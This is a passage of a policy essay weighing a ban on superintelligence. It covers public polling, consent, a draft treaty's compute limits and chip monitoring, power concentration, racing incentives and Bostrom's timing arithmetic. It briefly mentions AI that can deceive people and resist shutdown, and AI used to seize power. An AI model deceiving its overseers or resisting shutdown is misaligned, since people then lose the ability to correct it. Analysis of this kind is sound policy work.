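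Many countries already apply this principle to their constitutions. A legislature can change a tax with a bare majority because the next legislature can change it back, but changing the constitution often takes a larger majority or a referendum. Whether to build superintelligence would be a bigger decision than almost any constitutional amendment, and at present a company's board could make it. Of the three claims, this one holds up best if alignment is solved. It assumes only that the decision affects everyone and may be final, not that the outcome would be bad or that work is essential to a good life.

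### What do people say they want?

The best-known evidence is a survey that the Future of Life Institute released with its statement. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Campaigners often cite two of its results, 64% and 5%, and both need explanation.

The 64% combines two answers about "superhuman AI". In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30% of respondents said nobody should ever develop it, and 34% would allow it only after somebody had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. The firm classed 16% as ambiguous and another 16% as "bought in", meaning they would let companies develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

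The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) calls the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible" the supporters of the status quo. But the roughly 11% who chose normal business processes would presumably also let today's companies continue. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who was unsure or gave an ambiguous answer as an opponent.

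If alignment were solved, the public believed it, and everyone in the conditional group changed their mind, support would rise from 16% to 50% and opposition would fall from 64% to 30%. So more than half of the opposition in this survey depends on safety and control.

The survey also asked people to rate particular reasons for not developing superhuman AI, and here the results look quite different:

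| Reason not to develop it | Share who called it a good reason | If alignment is solved |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes impossible to control | 66% | Goes, if the AI has intent alignment |
| Humanity might become extinct | 66% | Shrinks, though misuse remains |
| Power concentrates in whoever creates it | 65% | Remains |
| It replaces human decision-making | 65% | Remains |
| AI improves beyond human intervention | 64% | Goes, if the AI has intent alignment |
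| It transforms human society and values | 61% | Remains |

Respondents gave the six reasons against building superhuman AI nearly equal scores, but this may not mean that Americans care about concentrated power as much as extinction. They rated each reason separately and never had to rank them, so someone who dislikes the whole idea might call every reason against it a good one, whatever they fear most. Many respondents also approved of reasons to build it. Solving major scientific challenges was a good reason according to 67%, and 66% said the same of creating abundance.

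Before answering, respondents read that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within "months or even weeks", and that critics warn of extreme risks. The description also mentioned enormous benefits, but it gave people a vivid picture of something many had never thought about. Better-informed people were more cautious. Among those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% took the cautious position that 64% took overall, against 49% of those who scored lowest. However, the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so it partly measured whether someone had heard about AI's risks. People who described themselves as experts were more willing to let development continue.

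Later polls find that the public wants AI to slow down but isn't settled on a ban. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted on 24–28 September 2026. In it, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% said too slowly. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports similar answers from February, when 63% said too quickly and 2% too slowly. Neither question mentioned superintelligence. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, a demand that an intent-aligned AI could satisfy.

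Public support for a ban seems to depend on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June and found that a majority preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Yet Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support that same month for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. Some voters may have backed the bill for its temporary pause. In late October, Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reported that over half of voters opposed *companies* building superintelligent AI, but this doesn't show whether they would accept a public project.

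A question about medicine hints at what people might want from AI that they knew was reliable. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, respondents had to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than people at reading medical scans. Only 3% wanted the AI to read scans alone, while 81% wanted an AI and a human together and 14% wanted only a human. The preference for human involvement might reflect a belief that human judgement matters in itself, or just a hope that two readers will catch more mistakes than one.

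### Whose consent?

All of these polls are of Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. If Americans voted to build superintelligence and Indians voted against it, Indians would still have to live with the result. Sanders recognises this when he says that people throughout the world must decide, but the US Congress doesn't represent them. His bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence everywhere, including in countries whose people might want it.

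No existing body could collect the whole world's consent, and future generations can't vote under any arrangement. A vote of governments would let dictators answer for people they never consulted. In a worldwide referendum, China and India would have over a third of the votes, and Chinese voters could not campaign freely. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would give the United States and China a veto over loosening its limits. That is at least workable, but the other 190 or so countries could reasonably object that nobody had asked them.

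These difficulties make it hard to know when the world has agreed, but they don't give a company the right to decide instead. If a village can't work out how to hold a fair vote on damming its river, the builder can't go ahead without one. Yet if the village never settles on a voting method, it will never have a dam, even if nearly everyone wants one. Advocates who make consent a condition for building superintelligence should therefore say how people could give it.

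### How consent could end a ban

The petition doesn't define how strong public support must be before the ban is lifted. Tegmark has defended calling for a rule before settling its details. According to thezvi, he pointed out that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of starting a ban, but a vague condition causes more trouble when somebody wants to lift the ban, because opponents of lifting it can always say that support isn't strong enough yet.

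The 2025 survey shows how much the threshold for consent matters. If everyone who wanted proof of safety received it, and everyone classed as ambiguous also decided in favor, 66% would support superhuman AI. That is well above a simple majority but just short of two-thirds. Ireland's 2018 vote to end its constitutional ban on abortion also fell just short of two-thirds, at 66.4%, and most people regarded it as a landslide.

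Ireland's method may be more useful than its result. Before the referendum, an assembly of 99 citizens spent several weekends hearing from experts and campaigners on both sides, and then made recommendations. A similar assembly on superintelligence could consider questions that a short survey can't cover, such as who would control the system and whether a later government could switch it off. It would also offer some protection against salesmanship. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, remembers hearing there that "we need to sell the public on AGI", because otherwise people would be angry and wouldn't let the company build it. A company that won a vote by hiding the risks, or by using AI to manipulate voters, wouldn't have their consent.

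If the public agreed to building superintelligence after a fair process, the argument from consent would no longer support a ban. It would even count against keeping one, since a minority would then be imposing its choice on everyone else. A public refusal also binds people, including those who might die waiting for a cure. So the argument can't justify the permanent ban that Sanders wants unless later voters remain free to repeal it.

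Consent to superintelligence would be harder to withdraw than most other kinds of consent. A patient can leave a medical trial, but voters who approved a superintelligence could reverse that decision only if the system still accepted correction from a legitimate process and nobody had taken control of that process. They would have much better reason to approve a system that later generations could switch off.

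## Would a ban prevent these harms, and could it cause some of them?

In 1920 the United States banned the sale of alcohol, which was ruining many lives. Americans drank less at first, but criminals took over much of the trade, and the country repealed the ban in 1933. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, worked much better. Only a few companies made those chemicals, and they soon had substitutes to sell.

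Alcohol and ozone-depleting chemicals both did serious harm, so the seriousness of a harm doesn't settle whether a ban is the right response. A ban on superintelligence would have to cover the AI that causes the harm, be enforceable, and do better than narrower measures such as licences, shared control and AI that refuses unlawful orders. Superintelligence resembles the ozone-depleting chemicals in that few companies are close to making it, but many people badly want it and would accept no substitute, as with alcohol.

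### Which AI would a ban have to cover?

Most of the harms could begin with AGI, or with AI that is expert in only a few fields. The division below is a rough judgement, since nobody has built AGI or seen how people use it.

| Argument for a ban | What could begin with AGI or less | What probably needs superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power | A coup in one country, using loyal robots and software | Domination of every other country |
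| Misuse by many | Cyberattacks, and help with known diseases | Entirely new kinds of weapon |
| Gradual disempowerment | Replacement of workers, soldiers and officials | An economy that no person can understand |
| Permanent mistakes | A constitution that copies of an AGI enforce | Rapid settlement of other stars |
| Lack of consent | Any of these changes, imposed without a vote | The same, on a larger scale |

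A general who wants loyal robots doesn't need them to outperform humans at everything. 80,000 Hours warns that a small group with a huge AI workforce could take over existing institutions, or amass enough wealth to make them obsolete. Neither would require AI workers smarter than all of humanity. Misuse requires the least capability. An OpenAI model has already broken into a well-defended test network for about $50, and a ban on superintelligence would do nothing about that model.

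A ban that stopped development just short of superintelligence could prevent much of the worst harm. Most of the ways Torges describes of gaining control over humanity's future depend on one country dominating all the others, which would be harder with AGI alone. But such a ban would leave people exposed to their own rulers, who could use AGI to replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused an order.

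Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, argues that governments should prohibit some AI development, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, but manage powerful general AI. General AI already exists, and he expects it to raise many borderline cases that need strong institutions. His approach roughly means prohibiting the AI in the table's right-hand column and regulating the AI in the middle one. It works only if AI can stay powerful and general for a while without becoming superintelligent.

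The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues aims to stop development before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research, so it doesn't rely on such an interval. They chose this limit to prevent a runaway, but it would also prevent coups and job losses that require AGI. A lower limit protects more against every harm in the table, but it also takes away more of what people want from AI.

Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, considers a later pause, in which developers would build human-level AI, use it to help with the remaining problems, and stop before superintelligence. He notes that this wouldn't help with misuse, because the human-level AI would already have to refuse unethical tasks and be impossible to trick. The pause would also have to come before AI began rapidly improving itself. Dickens expects AI to be better at AI research than at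 philosophy, so the last safe moment to stop might pass before the AI could help with the moral questions.

Even the treaty's early limit may now come too late. When Scher and colleagues wrote it in 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much. They warned that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which takes more invasive monitoring. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported rapid advances at the two companies in fields including cybersecurity and AI research. A treaty that stopped new training today but let people run every existing model would allow some of the harms in the middle column to continue.

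### How would governments enforce it?

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Inspectors would enforce these limits by monitoring AI chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip widely used for AI, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

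The owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and checks on the chips' workload to make sure nobody was training a forbidden model.

Scher and colleagues calculated how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the ceiling, and judged how easily governments could find them:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How hard it is to find |
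|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | A little over a day | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | May be quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |

The largest data centres are easier to find because they use as much electricity as a small city and their power lines are visible in satellite images. Smaller clusters are harder to find, and a thousand chips could fit in an ordinary building and exceed the compute ceiling in under two weeks. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to reach the largest sites on the first day but to need up to two years to find the smallest. They also think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China.

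Passing the ceiling wouldn't by itself produce a superintelligence. Suppose building one took 10²⁷ operations (an invented figure). A secret cluster of 10,000 H100s would need more than three years. But if secret researchers cut the necessary computation by a factor of three each year, as the whole field has been doing, then after three years the same cluster could build one in about six weeks. A small hidden team would probably make slower progress, though it could learn from anything other researchers published.

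For this reason the treaty would restrict research too. Nobody could work on more efficient AI chips, or on methods that made general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, unless the authorities allowed and monitored the work. Nobody could fund, teach or publish research that the treaty prohibited outright. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, could continue. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

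Scher and colleagues think watching AI experts is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them. But they also estimate that millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Watching the experts would slow a secret project, but it might miss a newcomer with a good idea.

Countries would respond to a violation with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or in an emergency, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips, or bomb the data centre. The other members would agree not to retaliate, provided the attack was necessary and proportionate. The authors want force to be a last resort, but they think a treaty without it would not deter a determined government.

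Enforcement would be weakest against the United States and China, the two countries best able to build superintelligence. Inspectors could visit a suspected secret site only if the Executive Council agreed unanimously, and at first these two countries would be its only members. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, which a smaller country outside the Council could not do. If one did, the other would have to rely on its spies and on whistleblowers, whom the treaty would protect and offer asylum.

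### Could the enforcers become the danger?

People who want a ban because they fear concentrated power have reason to worry about how it would be enforced. Two governments would supervise nearly all the world's large AI clusters, and might be able to switch off the chips remotely. Aguirre describes chips that work only in an approved location, connect only to approved chips, or stop after a set amount of computing until an authority renews their licence. An authority could refuse renewal to stop a dangerous model, but a dishonest one could also do so to shut down an opposition party's AI a week before an election.

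Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse central control of AI infrastructure and the tracking of researchers. But they argue that the present course is far more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. To limit abuse, they propose that countries share control and that the authorities have narrow powers and work transparently.

The reply is persuasive as long as the enforcers obey their own ban. They could stop other people from using AI, but they would have no superintelligent soldiers or officials of their own. Their inspectors would still be human and could refuse an order, leak a document or resign. Rulers would therefore still depend on other people, and that dependence has restrained them until now.

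There would be much less reason for reassurance if an enforcer cheated, because a government that secretly built superintelligence while inspectors held everyone else back would face no rival of similar power. The comparison with one to ten people also assumes that the alternative to the treaty is superintelligence under today's rules. Someone who thinks countries could develop good safeguards before building superintelligence, even without a ban, would compare the treaty with a less frightening future.

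Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, worries that a ban would create a monopoly. In a debate with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (Shapira, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*), he argued that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do so, perhaps one run by a cartel of governments.

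If alignment were solved, people would need fewer such experiments. But Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their ban, and someone would have to own that project. So Ball's objection applies mainly to temporary bans, because a ban intended to be permanent would need no official builder.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith supports preparing to slow AI down but worries that many international schemes would concentrate power. He works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity. The pressure to centralise comes mostly from having to hold everyone to the same limit, so a single company that slows down voluntarily creates much less of it. He finds it "quite unobvious" whether some kinds of restraint would increase or reduce concentration of power.

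That uncertainty seems right, because a ban's effects depend so much on its details. The draft treaty lets the Council amend it without the consent of the other members, who can only make recommendations. A version that gave more countries a vote and let courts review decisions to disable chips would be slower to run but harder for one or two governments to abuse.

### Who gains when everyone has to stop?

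A freeze would keep competitors where they stood when it began. According to Mills, who cites more than two dozen sources, Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell. Those models had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field, but an unreleased version of Claude had helped an Anthropic mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Under the draft treaty, people could keep running models trained before it took effect. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed its training ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. Their owners could train them further with up to 10²³ operations, but a new company could not train a rival model from scratch at the same scale. The leading companies might therefore keep their advantage for as long as the ban lasted. Models that anyone can download would give the public some counterweight, but not against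 a better, unreleased model.

A rule that stopped companies from releasing models but let them keep using those models internally would be worse. It would reduce misuse by the public but give a few executives exclusive access, which Forethought identifies as one way to prepare a coup. Mills reports that people inside and outside the companies have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A ban meant to prevent concentration of power would have to cover internal use too, perhaps by requiring companies to delete their strongest models or let inspectors lock them away. Inspectors would find it much harder to prove that nobody had kept a copy of a model than to count chips in a warehouse.

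States that cheat could gain even more. In an open democracy, journalists and opposition politicians might expose a secret project, but a dictatorship can jail them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the US would give up its technological lead under their treaty. They also imagine leaders having to decide whether to abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves, in case someone else is already secretly doing so.

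Solving alignment might make this temptation stronger. Carlsmith points out that a race between two countries isn't necessarily a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, a country expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. That country has a good reason to hold back as long as its rival does.

Suppose both governments think this way. Each scores a future it leads at 100, a shared future at 70, a future its rival leads at 20, and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both race, each has an even chance of winning. The scores are invented, but the extinction risks in the first column of results are Carlsmith's.

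| What the countries do | Average score with the extinction risks | Average score if alignment is solved |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 63 | 70 |
| This country races alone | 50 | 100 |
| Both race | 29 | 60 |
| Only the rival races | 8 | 20 |

When the extinction risks are included, a country that breaks the ban alone lowers its score from 63 to 50, so neither country wants to break it first. If alignment is solved, breaking the ban alone raises a country's score from 70 to 100, and racing is better whatever the rival does. Both countries then race and score 60 each, less than the 70 each would get if both kept to the ban.

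If alignment is solved, governments no longer have to fear losing control of superintelligence, and that fear might have led them to keep their promises under a ban. Fear of concentrated power is a weaker motive, because a leader who expects to hold the power has less reason to object. Fear of misuse might be a stronger one. If both governments believed that superintelligence would soon give terrorists a plague that no vaccine could stop, winning the race would be worth far less to them. Without a shared fear like this, the ban would depend more heavily on inspections and threats.

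### Would people use the time?

*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues that a pause has a large advantage over research on any single danger because it gives people time to work on all of them. Michael Dickens lists eight groups of problems, including misuse, mass unemployment, moral error and the treatment of animals and AI systems. He thinks leaving even one unsolved could make the future catastrophically bad.

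A modest improvement on all eight problems can help more than completely solving one. Suppose each had an independent 80% chance of being solved in time. The chance of solving all eight would be only 17%. A research programme that completely solved one problem would raise this to 21%, while a pause that raised each problem's chance to 90% would raise it to 43%. These figures are invented, and the calculation exaggerates the danger if people could survive one of the failures and repair it later.

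The case for a pause is also stronger for these harms than for misalignment in one respect. AI companies are trying to solve alignment because they need AI that works, but Dickens says they mostly ignore the other problems, apart from a weak effort at Anthropic on a few of them, such as AI welfare.

Dickens concedes that a pause might not improve the chances of solving these problems, because most people don't care about some of them. Moral philosophers are close to a consensus that factory farming is wrong, yet it continues, and another 20 years of philosophical discussion might not change that. He also allows that an aligned superintelligence might handle these problems better than people would, without anyone directing it to, but only if it had good values of its own.

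The concession matters less for the dangers that most people recognise. During a pause, software companies could repair security holes that AI had found, governments could stockpile vaccines and protective equipment, and legislatures could decide whom military robots should obey. But they might do none of this, and a pause would make the problems seem less urgent. The leaders who would have to limit their own power would have the least reason to hurry.

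A short pause may achieve little. *Stop AI now* points out that a country that stops alone would have months or perhaps a few years before its rivals catch up, and nobody knows everything that people would have to work out in that time. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that countries will either pause with too small a coalition or not pause at all. That prediction is reasonable for a badly prepared attempt. But *Stop AI now* expects stopping to become harder with each day of delay, as companies get richer and build more data centres.

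Dickens recognises that a global pause would be difficult to achieve, but expects it to be easier than solving every problem quickly without one. He gives no estimate for either. He also says that no alternative looks clearly better. A reader who supports slowing down replied that the best time to do it would be when AI could greatly speed up work on these problems, and that the people arranging it should take more care not to concentrate power. Waiting until then would make the slowdown more productive, but AI would also be more dangerous by that point.

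### How would a temporary ban end?

A government could reasonably say that it will lift the ban when nobody can use superintelligence to seize power, but nobody could prove that this condition had been met. Engineers can attack a security system for a year and report that they failed to break in, but they can't test whether a president elected in 30 years will persuade the courts, the army and the foreign keyholders to go along with him.

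Each extra condition makes the ban harder to lift. If five conditions each had an independent one-in-two chance of being met at any review, all five would be met at about one review in 32. The draft treaty has a review every three years, so the ban would last about a century on average. In practice, the wait would be shorter because much of the progress made before one review would carry over to the next. But if nobody could ever show that one of the conditions had been met, the ban would be permanent.

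Conditions also let people with other aims keep the ban in place. Ball told Tegmark that a licensing system might come to require that AI cause no job losses, and that established businesses would then use the rule as a "cudgel" against technologies that threatened them. Similarly, a government that benefited from the ban could always extend it by finding that power was still too concentrated somewhere.

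Ball was answering a proposal from Tegmark, who wants lawmakers to use the kind of safety standards they apply to medicines and nuclear power, which wouldn't require them to define superintelligence. A company would have to show independent experts that its system's harms were acceptably small, much as a reactor's builder has to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years (Shapira). This suits dangers that come from the product itself. For example, a company could demonstrate that its model refuses to help design a plague. But the danger that someone will use the model to seize power depends on who owns it and who governs the country, and both can change after the experts approve the model.

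A better condition would describe safeguards that people can build and inspect. For example, the law could require that no individual can copy or retrain the model, that several countries hold the keys, and that outside experts have spent two years failing to bypass these controls. Everyone would then know what they had to do, and opponents would have to point to a test that had failed, although meeting the condition wouldn't prove that power was safe forever.

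*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* says a temporary pause could plausibly become something like a permanent one. It notes that demands for strict rules have grown as AI has improved, and might keep growing. A ban could weaken those demands by stopping the improvement. After 15 quiet years, voters might no longer see why they had been afraid, and end the ban before anyone had built the safeguards.

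Much therefore depends on what happens if governments can't agree. The draft treaty has no end date, so either the United States or China could keep it in force by refusing to loosen it. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and would still risk attack if it tried to build superintelligence. If the treaty instead expired after ten years unless both countries renewed it, either could end it by doing nothing, and both would spend the ninth year preparing to race.

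## What does a ban cost if alignment is solved?

About 64 million people will die in 2026, most of them from disease and old age. A superintelligence that did what people asked might prevent many such deaths in later years, so a ban could lead to deaths as well as prevent them.

Solving alignment weakens the case for a ban because it removes the danger that most supporters of a ban fear most and makes the benefits of superintelligence more likely. Suppose that building superintelligence while alignment is unsolved carries a 40% chance of disaster (an invented figure). If people avoid that disaster, they still face the 23% chance that Torges gives of a few people taking permanent control. Suppose also that nobody else would benefit if this happened. People would then have a 46% chance of getting the benefits, and solving alignment would raise that to 77%. If superintelligence could end all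 deaths at once, each year that a ban delayed it would mean about 30 million more deaths on average before alignment was solved and 49 million afterwards.

### What would people give up?

The largest benefit that advocates claim is longer life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects superintelligence to find cures for all diseases and make old people young again. It might regrow the neurons that an Alzheimer's patient has lost, or destroy every cell of a tumour without the side effects of chemotherapy. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, people would live about 1,400 years on average.

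Faster economic growth would also make people much richer, but a short delay would take away less of this benefit. People who survive the delay would still get rich later, though those who die during it would get nothing. Extra money also matters less to people who already have plenty. Bostrom summarises a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which the risk worth taking for growth depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. In the model, people should accept far more risk if AI also lengthens their lives. A permanent ban, however, would give up the growth for good, and billions of people are still poor enough for extra money to change their lives.

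Bostrom's third benefit is protection. An aligned superintelligence could warn leaders about the consequences of their decisions, help them avoid wars, and counter new biological weapons. But a ban that worked would also prevent some of those weapons, because only superintelligence could invent them.

Weaker or specialised AI could supply some of these benefits. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, already helps researchers develop drugs, and it couldn't run a police state. Similar systems could design vaccines, read scans and find security holes in software. AGI could probably supply much of the growth, though the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid AGI too. Reversing old age is the benefit most likely to need superintelligence, but nobody knows whether it does.

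Bostrom doubts that weaker AI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long trials and then reach billions of people. Treatments invented by a superintelligence would face some of the same delays. He accepts that a breakthrough against ageing would change his conclusions. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence with no greater risk of dying first than they would face in ten years at today's rates. His case for speed depends on how likely such a breakthrough is, but he doesn't estimate this.

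### When is a year's delay worthwhile?

A simple calculation shows how much safer a delay would have to make superintelligence to justify the deaths in the meantime. It counts only people who are alive now. Let

- *m* be the share of them who die in a year
- *r* be the chance of a bad outcome if people build superintelligence now
- *r*′ be the chance of a bad outcome if they wait a year
- *L* be the share of the benefit that people lose in the bad outcome.

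Count the full benefit as 1, and count living and dying as people do today as 0. If people build now, each can expect 1 − *rL* on average. If they wait, a share *m* die first and get nothing, and the others can expect 1 − *r*′*L*. The average is then (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*′*L*). Waiting is better if this is greater than 1 − *rL*, which simplifies to

*L*(*r* − *r*′) > *m*(1 − *r*′*L*)

The left side is what people gain from the lower risk, and the right side is what is lost by those who die waiting.

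INED's *All countries*, which uses United Nations projections, gives 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people for 2026, so *m* is 0.77%. If *r* is Torges's 23%, the answer depends mostly on *L*:

| What the bad outcome means for most people | *L* | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| They still get nearly all the benefit | 0.1 | 7.6 percentage points |
| They get half of it | 0.5 | 1.4 points |
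| They are no better off than without superintelligence | 1 | 0.6 points |
| They lose as much as they would have gained | 2 | 0.2 points |

If a dictator kept the new medicine for his friends, a delay would only have to reduce the risk from 23% to 22.4%. If he gave it to everyone and left them mostly alone, as optimists about one-person rule expect, the delay would have to remove a third of the risk in a single year. Torges says some of the possible outcomes would be much worse than others, so no single value of *L* covers them all.

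The calculation also limits how long a delay could be worthwhile. At this year's death rate, 23% of people would die in about 34 years. If *L* is 1, removing the whole risk would therefore justify a ban of at most 34 years, and a shorter one in practice because the people now alive are getting older. A permanent ban would be much worse for them because they would never get the benefit. It would be better for them than building superintelligence only if *L* were above about 4.3, meaning an outcome far worse than everyone's death.

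The most important assumption is that superintelligence would immediately save everybody who would otherwise die. If it could save only half of these people in its first year, perhaps because hospitals needed time to adopt the treatments, the required cuts would halve. They would also halve if specialised AI could save half of these people without superintelligence.

Torges's figure is also an imperfect choice for *r* because it doesn't measure the risk of building superintelligence today and leaves out misuse and gradual disempowerment. Raising *r* to 40% to include those risks would lower the required cut only slightly, to about 0.5 percentage points when *L* is 1, but would leave much more risk for a delay to remove. If good safeguards had already brought *r* below 0.77%, even removing all the remaining risk would not justify a one-year delay.

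An average also leaves out the conflict between the old and the young. With *L* at 1, an 80-year-old who has a 5% chance of dying this year should accept a delay only if it lowers the risk by at least four percentage points. For a healthy 20-year-old, a drop of about a twentieth of a point should be enough. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or ill have less to lose and more to gain, so anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier date.

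### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison some writers make. In his simplest example, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Building it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

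This example compares only building now and never building. People could also wait for the risk to fall before building. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates the best delay for many combinations of risk and progress in reducing it. In the version below, each future year counts 3% less than the one before, life after superintelligence is twice as good as life before it, and extra years matter less to people who already expect a long life.

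| Share of the remaining risk that each year removes | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | 4 days | 4.4 years |
| 10% | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years |

The longest delays are favoured when progress is neither very slow nor very fast. Both extremes favour an early start, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow, and people soon have what they were waiting for if it is very fast.

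These delays are short partly because Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, more than three times the actual rate. He gets this figure by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, but most people now alive won't die until late in that period. Suppose that *L* is 1, the risk starts at 23%, and each year of delay removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The break-even calculation then supports waiting a year or two with Bostrom's death rate, but about 11 years with this year's actual rate. The right answer is somewhat lower than 11 because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

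Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until people can build AGI, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest during the pause, because researchers could test the real system and have it help them. That makes sense for misalignment, but tests on a model can't rule out that a president will seize it, and the pause would come when the president had the most to gain by seizing it.

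### What do people want?

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of saying "not a word about consent", and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that people value their lives the way the calculation assumes. He expects that most people, if offered a 1,000-year life in return for a chance of being killed by AI in 2030, would think the question mad and refuse even a 1% risk. He gives no survey evidence, and people might answer differently if the danger were a dictatorship they would probably survive. But a policy that risks everyone's future to give people something they wouldn't choose needs a better defence than a gain in average life expectancy.

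In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objected that people also want to live in a world they understand, and want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for relatives may make the old want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but may also make the young want to hurry for their parents' sake. He agreed that his analysis leaves out any wish for humanity to continue. He also said that he wouldn't necessarily endorse its moral view overall, and had studied it as one part of a more plausible view.

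Another commenter pointed out that most people show little interest in living for centuries. Bostrom's paper offers some evidence that they would want more life when they neared the end of it. In one study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This doesn't show that people would want another thousand years, but it does suggest that those who think 80 years is enough may change their minds as they approach that age.

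Unequal access could also make the average misleading. If only 3,000 billionaires received the treatment, they would each gain 1,360 years, but average life expectancy would rise by about four hours.

### If future generations count

The reasoning so far gives no weight to people who haven't been born. Oliver Habryka, another critic in the same discussion, argued that on this view, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. A defender of Bostrom replied that most people do care far more about the living, and cited a study in which people asked about human extinction in the plainest terms didn't consider it uniquely bad.

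Suppose that for every person now alive, nine more (an invented number) will live later and matter just as much, and that these future people would get the same benefits whether superintelligence came this year or next. A year's delay would then lead to deaths only among people alive now, a tenth of the total, while a permanent dictatorship would affect everyone. With *L* at 1, the cut in risk needed to justify the delay falls from 0.6 points to 0.06. If humanity could last for millions of years, almost any lasting reduction in risk would justify it.

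Even a modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer delay. One commenter reran Bostrom's simplest timing calculation with a 20% initial risk that fell by a tenth each year. People who cared only about themselves would wait eight months before launching superintelligence and could expect about 1,120 more years of life. If they would give up 10% of those years for future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect about 1,008.

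But future people also need humanity to survive the delay. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of building AGI against other dangers that build up during the wait, such as war or an engineered plague. The best time to build is when another year of waiting would remove no more risk than it added. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. If other dangers had a 0.1% chance each year of destroying humanity's future (again an invented figure), a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk from superintelligence by at least about 0.08 percentage points, even for someone who gave no special weight to people now alive.

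Counting future people makes a long delay much easier to justify but does little to justify a permanent ban, because future people would lose the benefits too. Unless *L* is very high, they would want their ancestors to build superintelligence carefully rather than never build it.

### If the outcome could be worse than death

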